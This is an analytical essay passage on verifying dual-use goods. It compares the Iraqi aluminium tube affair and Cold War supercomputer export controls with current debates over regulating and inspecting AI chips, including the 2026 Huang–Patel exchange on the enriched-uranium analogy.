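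The CIA believed the tubes' apparent use in rockets was a disguise. It had some reason to, since Iraq had hidden most of its nuclear programme before 1991 and Iraq's agent had just told a story about race cars. But when Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story" and took it as further support for the centrifuge theory. The commission wrote that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". The Washington Post (2003) reported that the tubes carried an inscription including the word "rocket", but a buyer who wanted to deceive inspectors could have ordered that too.

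The Energy Department was right about the tubes but made a similar mistake with other goods. It joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because Iraq was shopping for magnets and balancing machines, which are also dual-use. The department conceded that it had no evidence that the magnets were for nuclear work, and inspectors later found that Iraq had used earlier magnets in missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. The commission called the department's position "flawed". One of the department's analysts admitted that it had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

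### Rockets, drawings and committee minutes

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after almost four years away. At the Nasser factory they found workers making rockets, and about 13,000 finished rockets. The rocket bodies were made from older tubes of the same alloy and size as the disputed ones. Iraq had owned 160,000 of these older tubes in 1989 and still had more than 66,000 in 1996, but many had corroded outdoors, which gave it a reason to buy more.

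In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, his report to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei said that Iraq had handed over design documents, procurement records, committee minutes and samples, and that inspectors had interviewed Iraqi staff. The inspectors used this evidence to work out why the tubes' specifications kept changing. Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The rocket copies worked badly, and several committees altered the figures over the following years. The inspectors could match the changes the ministry approved with the requests Iraq then sent to suppliers.

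ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed for that use. He also said the agency would keep investigating. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country for weapons programmes and questioned the people who had run them. *Nuclear*, a chapter of its 2004 findings, explains why the order specified such precise tubes, the feature that had looked most suspicious. In 2000, a committee of 17 tried to make the rockets more accurate by making them more uniform. Drawings from 1997 let a tube's mass vary by 150 grams either way, and the committee cut this to 30 grams.

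No examination of the tubes could have revealed the reasons for their design. Some of the new figures had little engineering basis. Committee members tightened specifications partly to look effective to a demanding minister, and the lead production engineer asked for wall thickness twice as uniform as the rocket needed because he feared having to pay for rejected tubes. The protective coating, which the CIA had associated with centrifuges, was there to prevent more corrosion.

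The Iraq Survey Group found an inconsistency in the explanation that the tubes were for rockets. In mid-2002, Iraqi engineers began trying to make tubes in Iraq. Their cruder tubes flew well enough for the army to approve them in January 2003, yet Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian firm for more precise ones when the war began. The investigators attributed this mostly to bureaucratic momentum and fear of superiors, which is plausible but could explain almost any inconsistency.

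The stronger evidence is that several independent findings agreed. Iraqi officials had reasons to deny a nuclear purpose, and the government could have forged its minutes. Thousands of finished rockets and a stock of tubes that inspectors had seen in 1996 would have been much harder to fake. The investigators also found no design for a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminium rotor, and American intelligence had not detected Iraq buying the tens of thousands of bearings and end caps that so many centrifuges would need. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, testified in October 2004 that the tubes were solely for conventional rockets, according to the Arms Control Association. The group's written finding that rockets were the best explanation is a little more cautious and seems about right.

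### How a tube differs from a chip

Strong aluminium tubes have many uses outside nuclear work, and a state with an 81 mm rocket programme needs them in large numbers. The seized shipment was therefore good evidence that Iraq was breaking sanctions but weak evidence that it was enriching uranium. Similarly, an inspector who finds an unregistered rack of GPUs has good evidence that someone broke the registration rules but weak evidence that the chips were put to a dangerous use.

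To get from the tubes to a bomb, Iraq would have had to design a working centrifuge, machine the rotors, obtain the other parts, run thousands of centrifuges together for months or years to enrich uranium, and then build a weapon from it. American agencies had long estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon, even with some foreign help. The Energy Department thought it would take much longer with these tubes.

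Switching the tubes from rockets to centrifuges would also have taken a long time. A machinist could thin one tube fairly quickly, but an enrichment plant needs many, and the IAEA doubted that Iraq could manage the redesign at all. Inspectors who visited every few months would have had several chances to notice such a project. They would have far fewer chances to notice a change of program on a chip.

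A change of use would also have altered the tubes physically. To make a rotor, someone would have to cut away most of a tube's wall, after which it could not be made into a rocket. A finished rocket is equally hard to mistake for a rotor. The purpose was therefore difficult to determine only while the tubes were unfinished, and the factory's finished rockets showed how the earlier tubes had been used. A chip can be switched to another use and back without any physical change.

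## The dispute over comparing chips with enriched uranium

In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The United States limits which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Huang wants to sell more there. Patel said he had no settled view on the sales and would play devil's advocate, according to his transcript, *Jensen Huang*.

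Patel's example was Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had announced a few days earlier but kept from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in an operating system designed to be secure for 27 years. Patel asked whether China would threaten American security if it had enough chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. He suggested that AI was like enriched uranium because it had good uses and bad ones, and "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries".

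Huang called this "a lousy analogy". Patel replied that a chip was not a nuclear weapon but that it "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang said the same was true of microprocessors, DRAM (the working memory in ordinary computers) and electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States already restricts the technology for making the most advanced DRAM. Huang answered that plenty of DRAM and ordinary processors still go to China, and that they should.

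Patel's premise was wrong as stated, because countries do send one another enriched uranium as reactor fuel. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as "essentially an export cartel" that supplies some countries for energy and refuses others. Suppliers choose their buyers and set terms, as Russia does with its fuel for China's breeder reactor. This selective trade is closer to the policy Patel was defending than a total ban would be.

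Each man also made an argument that suited the other's side of the comparison. Huang said China had "already reached that threshold and beyond", meaning that it had enough computing power for the danger Patel described. Patel said there was no threshold and that any extra computing power helped. Nuclear weapons come much closer to having a threshold than AI does. AI Frontiers observes that a state either has a bomb or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its standing, while the value of AI rises gradually. So if chips were like uranium, Huang would have a fairly strong case, since a state that already has enough uranium for a bomb gains less from more. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a commentary on the interview, agrees with Patel that there is no point at which a military stops benefiting from more computing power.

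Patel had also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who prefers a stronger comparison. On 20 January 2026, when Washington was about to allow sales of one of Nvidia's better chips to China, Amodei said such sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He repeated the line in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January, as Fortune (2026) reported. He added in the essay that the seller was then "bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing".

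The addition was a response to the claim that selling chips helps America win by spreading its technology. Amodei argues that profit on one component does not make up for a large strategic loss, which is true of any sale that does enough harm. But the comparison depends on the assumption that selling chips does that much harm. The evidence for this has to come from his other claims that chips and chip-making tools are the main bottleneck for powerful AI, that China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and that those years are likely to be the critical ones.

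Huang returned to the subject as a guest speaker at Stanford University. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying, "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs". He said he recommended the GPUs to his children but did not recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

That answers Amodei's wording well, since nobody has an innocent use for a warhead, but it is weaker when applied to the chips in dispute. In the April interview, Huang put the number of Nvidia GPUs at several hundred million. Researchers count about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so even if Nvidia had made all of them, they would be less than a tenth of its GPUs. Nearly all of Huang's billion people must own other Nvidia GPUs, mostly graphics cards for games, which Amodei was not objecting to.

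Neither man is a neutral judge. Nvidia would earn money from the sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

### Weapon, fuel, ore or centrifuge

The most careful version of the comparison is in an appendix to the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which sets two production chains side by side. Miners dig up uranium ore and turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that ends up below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow, difficult and expensive, and an outsider could in principle monitor it. Both chains also have numerical measures of quality, such as enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

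Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could track chips much as they track uranium, with serial numbers, inspections and records of each transfer. Chips might be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. They also argue that nuclear controls are part of the reason no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon, though they acknowledge that North Korea built its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks.

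Sastry and colleagues qualify the comparison in a footnote. They say that a chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant, because enrichment changes the uranium, while training passes data through the chip and leaves it unchanged. The counterpart of enriched uranium would then be the finished model.

People who compare chips with "nuclear" things have thus had at least four different things in mind:

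| Nuclear counterpart of a chip | Who suggests it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weapon | Amodei | A weapon has no civilian use |
| Enriched uranium | Patel | Uranium has few uses, and reactors use it up |
| Yellowcake | Sastry and colleagues, by its place in their diagram | Enrichment transforms yellowcake, while training leaves a chip unchanged |
| Centrifuge | Sastry and colleagues, in their footnote | A uranium centrifuge does one kind of job |

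The centrifuge seems the best match for the chip. Both are machines that can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose, and governments control them because of what they can produce. But a centrifuge's product is much easier to judge. An inspector can take a sample from an enrichment plant and measure the percentage of U-235, which is a good guide to whether the uranium is suitable for a power station or a bomb. A trained model is a file of numbers, and nobody can read its abilities from the file in that way, so someone has to run the model and test it.

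Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the comparison. Anyone who finds enriched uranium can infer a fairly narrow set of purposes for it, whereas a highly capable model has many possible uses. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with the instruments that pick up nuclear material. Many nuclear inspections also depend on matching a sample's radiation to its exact composition, and chips have no comparable signature.

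For an agreement, the most important limit of the comparison is that trained models can be copied. Companies sometimes release a model's weights for anyone to download. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a person with moderate skill can use it without owning a large cluster. Bomb designs have leaked too, but historians of proliferation find that a design alone is often not enough, because the state still has to make the material. With a leaked model, the expensive part, training, is already done. Even a perfect register of the world's large clusters would not show who was running a copy on a few ordinary machines.

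### Where general use begins

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that AI chips are not like uranium, starting from their uses. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, making bombs and making electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but a government that controls uranium can inspect power stations without needing to ask what people do with the electricity.

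An AI chip can itself be put to countless uses, so an inspector checking that none of them is forbidden has to look at the work of the chip's owner or of whoever is renting it. The essay concludes that strict control would intrude on the privacy and freedom of "all people and industries", and that whoever ran the system might use it to entrench an authoritarian government. Its author spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the very risky uses and leave the rest private, and came to believe that there probably isn't one.

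This argument explains what is odd about Huang's mention of electricity. Nuclear controls can stop at electricity because the dangerous material stays in the reactor, and a customer cannot make a bomb out of the current. Some users of AI are in a similar position. A person asking a chatbot for a recipe has no access to the chips that run it, and an inspector could check the data centre without reading her questions. But a company that rents a thousand chips by the hour runs its own program on them and could be training a model, so the parallel with electricity fails in its case.

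Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements suggest that the essay was a little too pessimistic about technical methods, but they do not help with the harder part of the author's goal, distinguishing risky training from harmless training.

On the opposite view, parallel processors are to AI what enriched uranium is to nuclear weapons. The physics of a simple bomb is well known, and the main obstacle to building one is the huge industrial effort of producing the material. The basic design of a language model is also well known, and supervising every researcher who understands it would be hopeless. But chips come from a supply chain that spans continents and depends on companies with a great deal to lose. A government could restrict parallel processors without restricting the ordinary central processors that run most computers.

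The argument about manufacturing is sound, but the claim that parallel processors have only a few uses besides AI, such as games and cryptocurrency, is weak. In the April interview, Huang listed other uses, including molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics, particle physics, drug discovery and seismic surveys for energy companies. He was promoting his products, but the customers in these fields are real, and a strict limit on parallel processors would affect them all.

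*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defends strict chip rules without relying on the comparison with uranium. It discusses Plan A, a proposed deal under which the United States and China would regulate AI together. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips.

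The post compares this with American rules for drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record their sales. The paperwork is maddening for doctors and patients, and shortages occur, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and nobody thinks the rules have made the country a police state. The post's guess is that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance.

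Drugs are a better comparison than uranium in one way, because millions of people have good reasons to own them and governments control them anyway. But they are a poor guide to Plan A's most demanding rule, that a data centre must prove it runs the code it claims to run. A pharmacist records who bought the pills but does not check who takes them. Proving what code a data centre runs is much more like checking who takes the pills, and thedavidsj could find no private method for doing it.

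The two writers also differ on who would be inspected. The concern in the earlier essay is for everyone who uses computing. Astral Codex Ten replies, in effect, that hardly anyone owns the chips in question, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and a cheaper laptop or phone does not contain one. Plan A's designers estimate that someone cheating with consumer devices would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model.

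Some readers of the post were not reassured. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that nuclear technology is "dual use" but AI chips are "omni-use", because they are tuned-up versions of things that billions of people already own. Another answered that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food inspectors object to apple butter with an average of four rodent hairs per 100 grams but accept three, and enforcing that limit doesn't require a dictatorship. A third reader pointed out that nobody will pay extra for apple butter with more rodent hair, so producers have no reason to aim just under the limit, whereas chipmakers would have a strong reason to design the most powerful chip the law allowed.

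That is a fair warning for anyone drafting the rule, but a regulator can leave a wide margin below the chips it considers dangerous. The margin would shrink as consumer hardware improved. Plan A allows for this by suggesting that governments might have to tax consumer computing power, or require chips that cannot train AI, if its production were on course to double. On current trends, the doubling would come in the mid-2030s.

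### Learning from a poor match

In a 2025 review of 43 works, Hatz recorded the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, but she doesn't think it settles much. The works she reviewed use nuclear history for four kinds of problem: how societies first deal with a powerful new technology, how rival states compete over it, what international institutions might oversee it, and how a single country should regulate its safety. Few simply propose copying a nuclear rule.

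She finds three other uses. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Nuclear history also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal that grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and an AI treaty could fail for the same reason. Finally, bold proposals for AI are easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed international ownership of atomic energy.

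None of these uses requires chips to resemble uranium closely. Hatz argues that the warnings draw their lessons from the differences, because if a nuclear policy worked but would fail for AI, it is useful to know why.

This is a fair defence of studying the comparison, but it offers less support for acting on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, which is a direct transfer of policy, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer needs a close similarity. Her sample may also favour the comparison somewhat. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case, so most of the writers she studied had already decided that the history was worth using.

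### What innocent uses prove

Huang argues that because GPUs have many innocent uses, governments should not restrict them as they do uranium. Whether this follows depends on what the restriction is for.

A government deciding on an export has to compare a risk with a benefit. In the simplest terms, it should refuse the sale when

p × H > B

where *p* is how much the sale raises the chance of some serious harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *B* is the benefit that refusing would sacrifice. Innocent uses belong mostly in *B*. They show that a ban on all sales would be very costly, but they don't show that the risk is small. Governments restrict Xanax, strong aluminium tubes and reactor fuel, all of which have plenty of honest buyers.

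Huang's examples of microprocessors and electricity expose a gap in Patel's argument. Electricity is an input to nearly everything dangerous, so that alone cannot justify a restriction. But the formula gives different results for electricity and advanced chips. China generates plenty of its own electricity, as Huang stressed, so an American refusal to supply it would have almost no effect and *p* would be close to zero. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States. If that is roughly right, foreign chips would make a real difference.

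A large *B* is a reason to restrict sales more selectively. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 that does this. The rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries. The same chip may therefore need a licence in one country but not in another. As with the aluminium tubes, officials use the type of item only to decide which sales to examine. A wide range of innocent uses therefore shows that the type of item is a poor sole basis for control, not that governments should leave the item uncontrolled.

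Huang's better argument was that "it's a chip that they can make themselves". Refusing to sell a chip achieves nothing, however dangerous the buyer, if the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. AI Frontiers makes the same point more generally. It argues that AI has no input as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium, where an excludable input is one that its holders can keep from others. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, but the article predicts that Chinese firms will eventually catch up. Meanwhile, smugglers get chips to refused buyers, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips anyone needs.

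The article overstates the contrast when it says that nuclear technology depends on scarce and geographically concentrated raw materials. Many countries mine uranium. The real obstacle is enrichment, a technology that determined states have copied, just as they may copy chip-making. The two technologies probably differ only in how long and how completely other states can be kept from acquiring them.

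The evidence from 2026 suggests that China cannot yet fully replace American chips. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That admission supports AI Frontiers, because it means the controls leak. It also counts against Huang's claim in April, because people seldom pay smugglers for what they can buy as easily at home. Huang had conceded to Patel that Nvidia's chips were better, but argued that China could make up the difference by using more of its own. ChinaTalk considers his account of Chinese manufacturing the biggest stretch in the interview. It also thinks the debate about chips distracts from the machines that make them, since Chinese factories need foreign tools to produce even their present modest numbers.

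Restrictions also give China a reason to build substitutes, so their effect on *p* should fade. AI Frontiers therefore regards export controls as a way to gain time rather than to stop the spread of AI altogether.

None of this helps an inspector much. Suppose one in fifty foreign buyers of a certain chip would use it to build a dangerous AI system. A government might reasonably refuse to sell to all fifty if that one could do enough damage. But an inspector who later found the chip in fifty warehouses and accused every owner of building such a system would be wrong forty-nine times. An exporter can act on a small risk because refusing a sale loses business but doesn't accuse the buyer of anything. Accusing another state of breaking a treaty requires much stronger evidence.

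Huang can therefore be wrong about exports and still be right that a GPU is nothing like enriched uranium. Patel and Amodei were arguing about who should be allowed to buy chips. Even if they are right, their argument gives a verifier no way to tell how a chip has been used since it was sold.

Hickey (2024), cited by Hatz, draws on a Cold War treaty that banned a class of missiles and argues that the parties to an AI agreement should make permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart. Uranium already has a measurable difference of this kind in its level of enrichment, but a manufacturer would have to design one into chips.

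## The Cray computer sold to India, and the speed limits that followed

In the 1980s, India wanted to buy at least two American supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, to forecast the summer monsoon. The United States had to decide whether to export a machine that looks the same whatever it is calculating. According to *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a December 1986 article in The Christian Science Monitor, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers needed more than 150 hours, by which time six of the ten days would be over.

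A supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union, so American officials worried about what India might calculate with the machine and who else might get access to it.

India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor computer made by the American company Cray Research. In October 1987 it settled for the X-MP/14, which had one processor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the price was $20 million, and India was the first Third World country allowed to buy even this model. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models contained exactly the same technology and identical processors.

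The smaller model could therefore do much the same work, but more slowly. A calculation that used both processors of an X-MP/24 for two weeks would take about a month on an X-MP/14. That delay is a serious handicap in weather forecasting, because a forecast is useless once the weather has arrived, but a weapons designer can usually wait for the result.

Washington also attached conditions to the computer's use, and the two governments kept them secret. The Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped its demand for American operators and surprise inspections, which India saw as infringing its sovereignty. Yet Martin and Raghuram wrote in *Fray over Cray* (1996) that the computer, at the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, remained under direct American security until 1994, and that the United States had blocked its use in space and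 nuclear research. Americans may have guarded the machine while Indians ran it, which would fit both accounts.

### Supervising the user

Conditions of this kind grew out of an agreement between the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, which began to coordinate their exports in 1984. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, explains that the agreement at first covered only the ten or so fastest computers, listed by name. American officials settled the conditions of each sale informally with the manufacturer. Typical safeguards were 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what users did, and limits on who could use the machine.

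Under the strictest safeguards, according to *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996), the manufacturer's technicians ran the computer in a segregated building and gave the buyer only the results. The American and Japanese governments also restricted access to supercomputers at home. *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (State Department, 1985), the minutes of an American meeting, records that Japan had already refused about three dozen visas to limit such access.

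The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set out a buyer's obligations in a later standard plan, published in its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer could not use the computer to develop nuclear explosives, or missiles for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Security staff had to monitor the computer around the clock, approve every user, inspect programs where necessary, delete any that broke the terms, and keep usage logs for at least two years. The buyer needed permission to upgrade the computer or let anyone use it remotely, and American inspectors could visit at short notice to analyse any program the computer had run.

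The plan restricts "computational access", the ability to create, load or run a program. A bank customer whose transaction passes through an approved program does not have this access, and by the same test neither does someone who asks a chatbot a question.

One weakness of the standard plan is that the security staff work for the buyer. They might catch a researcher misusing the machine on his own initiative, but they would be poor protection against a government that decided to cheat. Stationing American staff at the site, as the United States did in Delhi for some years, deals with that problem, but the buyer has to agree.

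### What the safeguards achieved

Goodman and his co-authors judged that Cold War controls on computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer. Johnston (1998) gives the reasons in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. Early supercomputers were large, manufacturers built few of them, and each needed long support from its maker, so a stolen Cray would have been hard to hide and even harder to keep running.

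There is much less evidence about misuse of the machines the United States did sell than about smuggling. The best evidence comes from a 1992 Times of India article, recounted in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993) by Stuart Auerbach of The Washington Post. Indian engineers had wanted to use the Delhi computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and the centre turned them away. Cray, which hoped to sell India another machine, cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. The refusal does suggest that someone enforced the rules, but these engineers had asked openly. A designer who disguised missile work as weather research would have been harder to stop.

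The second sale failed. Around 1990, Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and the two governments spent two years arguing about safeguards. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports that the United States wanted Cray representatives stationed at the institute. India refused, and in December 1992 it withdrew from the deal. By then the machine was so outdated that Cray could not find another buyer and used it to test spare parts.

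A research institute is probably harder to supervise than a weather office, because researchers keep writing new programs. Forecasters run much the same ones every day, so an unfamiliar one stands out. American officials faced the same problem with a proposed sale of a Cray to Israeli universities. One opponent of that sale, quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray, the manufacturer, thought that a bomb-maker would not want to expose his data on an open network.

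The US Energy Department eventually supported the Cray sale to Israel but opposed sales of smaller computers to the universities. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb were less likely to be detected if they used in-house machines. This seems sensible, and it is a problem for any rule based on speed, because the department thought the slower computers were more dangerous.

Manufacturers complained most about lost sales. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, estimated that the controls remaining after 1993 cost American companies $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs, Johnston reports. India, meanwhile, had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param. By 1993 its makers had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, at $350,000 a machine. The latest model was supposedly 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India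 had given up on.

That figure probably overstates the performance of the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, warned that assembling the hardware for such a machine is not enough. Intel had spent hundreds of man-years learning to manage a similar one, and without the resulting software the hardware was "all but useless". Still, India could use the Param for weapons work without anyone's permission. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against such exports, said that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. Other supporters argued that the delay had held back Indian nuclear weapons. It may have, but India's 1974 explosion shows that a country can build a nuclear device without a Cray.

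### A limit in operations per second

As more companies made fast computers, listing them by name became impractical. In June 1991, the United States and Japan agreed to define a supercomputer by its speed. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991) gives the limit as 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The operations were theoretical because the score was calculated from the machine's design, with an adjustment for the length of the numbers it handled, so nobody had to run a program to measure it. Total Processing Performance, the score in today's American chip rules, is calculated in a similar way.

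MTOPS was a hardware marker, and the government had to keep raising the limit.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 / 7,000 | Military / civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
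| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

(The government announced another increase in July 1999.)

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. *Export Controls* (2000), by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. That made a single chip 15 to 20 times as fast as a machine that had counted as a supercomputer nine years earlier. Manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001, so the government set the new limit at 28,000.

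Export rules also applied to some consumer products. In 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer, which was fast enough to come under the American limits, and ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. In 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 games console over fears that its graphics hardware could help guide missiles.

From 1996, the rules also depended on who the buyer was, which was largely left to the exporter to judge. An American company could sell a 7,000 MTOPS computer to Russia without a licence if it believed the buyer was civilian. In February 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from the American firm Silicon Graphics for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each reportedly scored about 4,500 MTOPS. Silicon Graphics said the buyer had told it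 the computers were for environmental science. Johnston notes that the laboratory's own website said it designed nuclear explosives. The speed limit could have caught this sale only if the user had been correctly identified.

A computer could also be made faster after it was sold. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* describes an IBM machine in India that ran at 1.4 billion operations per second when IBM installed it in 1994. Two unlicensed upgrades in 1997 raised that to 5.8 billion.

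### When a limit stops making sense

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a way to tell whether any speed limit was worth having. They looked for two numbers. The lower one was the speed of the fastest computers that governments could no longer keep from spreading, because the machines were small, cheap and on sale through too many dealers. The upper one was the speed at which important military uses began, among those that needed more than such a computer. A limit below the lower number would be unenforceable, and a limit above the upper number would let the dangerous uses through. A useful limit therefore had to satisfy

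uncontrollable speed < limit < speed needed for military work

The study put the lower number at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and forecast that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and one group of battlefield uses at about 10,000. On those forecasts, ordinary computers would soon be able to do the military work that the limit was meant to prevent. The study recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

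The House Select Committee (1999), which was investigating Chinese acquisition of American technology, found that the study was a key element in the 1996 relaxation. The GAO doubted some of the evidence. In *Export Controls*, testimony on its 1998 findings, the GAO concluded that China, Russia and India could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

The GAO had a similar complaint about the 2002 increase. The government had said that ten companies would soon be selling computers near 190,000 MTOPS, but the GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found only one company doing so. Officials had relied on forecasts from the industry, which wanted the increase. So the government sometimes gave up control earlier than it had to, though the general trend was close to what the Stanford study had predicted.

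By then the limit had little to do with military danger. The GAO found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials said they had chosen the limit based on the market and what they thought they could control.

Clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work on one task over a network, made the problem worse. In 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS per machine, the GAO reported that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. It called the export controls "ineffective" because they applied to individual machines, so a buyer who could not get a fast computer could link many slower ones that needed no licence. The Stanford study had discussed clusters only briefly, but it had warned that a single speed score would not cover them well.

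American agencies disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department believed clusters had made fast computers impossible to control, while an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single fast machine. Both had a point, because a cluster does well on work that splits into separate pieces and badly on work that requires processors to constantly exchange results. Clusters were also hard to run, though a weapons laboratory could presumably afford the staff. Experts told the GAO that without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of problems and move the data by hand.

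### A new formula in 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the MTOPS formula. MTOPS gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly to handle video and sound. This could overstate their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Officials had considered counting processors instead, but specialists could not agree on what counted as a processor.

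The new score, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on long, precise numbers and then weights it by the type of processor:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here *R* is a processor's top speed in trillions of operations per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, as Cray's did. It is 0.3 for any other type. The bureau chose these weights to roughly reflect how much of its theoretical speed each type achieved on real scientific problems. The limit was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine with non-vector processors at 2.5 trillion.

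This better measured what a 2006 supercomputer could do for a scientist, but it did not solve the problem of clusters. The bureau set the limit with existing Chinese clusters in mind and concentrated on specialised machines that it still had some hope of controlling. The formula also depended on which use officials feared. It ignored short numbers because weapons simulations need long ones. AI relies heavily on short numbers, and the current chip score counts them.

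### Speed limits and supervision compared

Supercomputers had many innocent uses, including weather forecasting, car crash simulation and drug design. In 1987 few organisations could afford one, so an inspector who found a Cray in an unexpected place would at least have had reason to ask about it. By 2000 an office computer could match its processing speed, and an inspector would have learned almost nothing from finding one.

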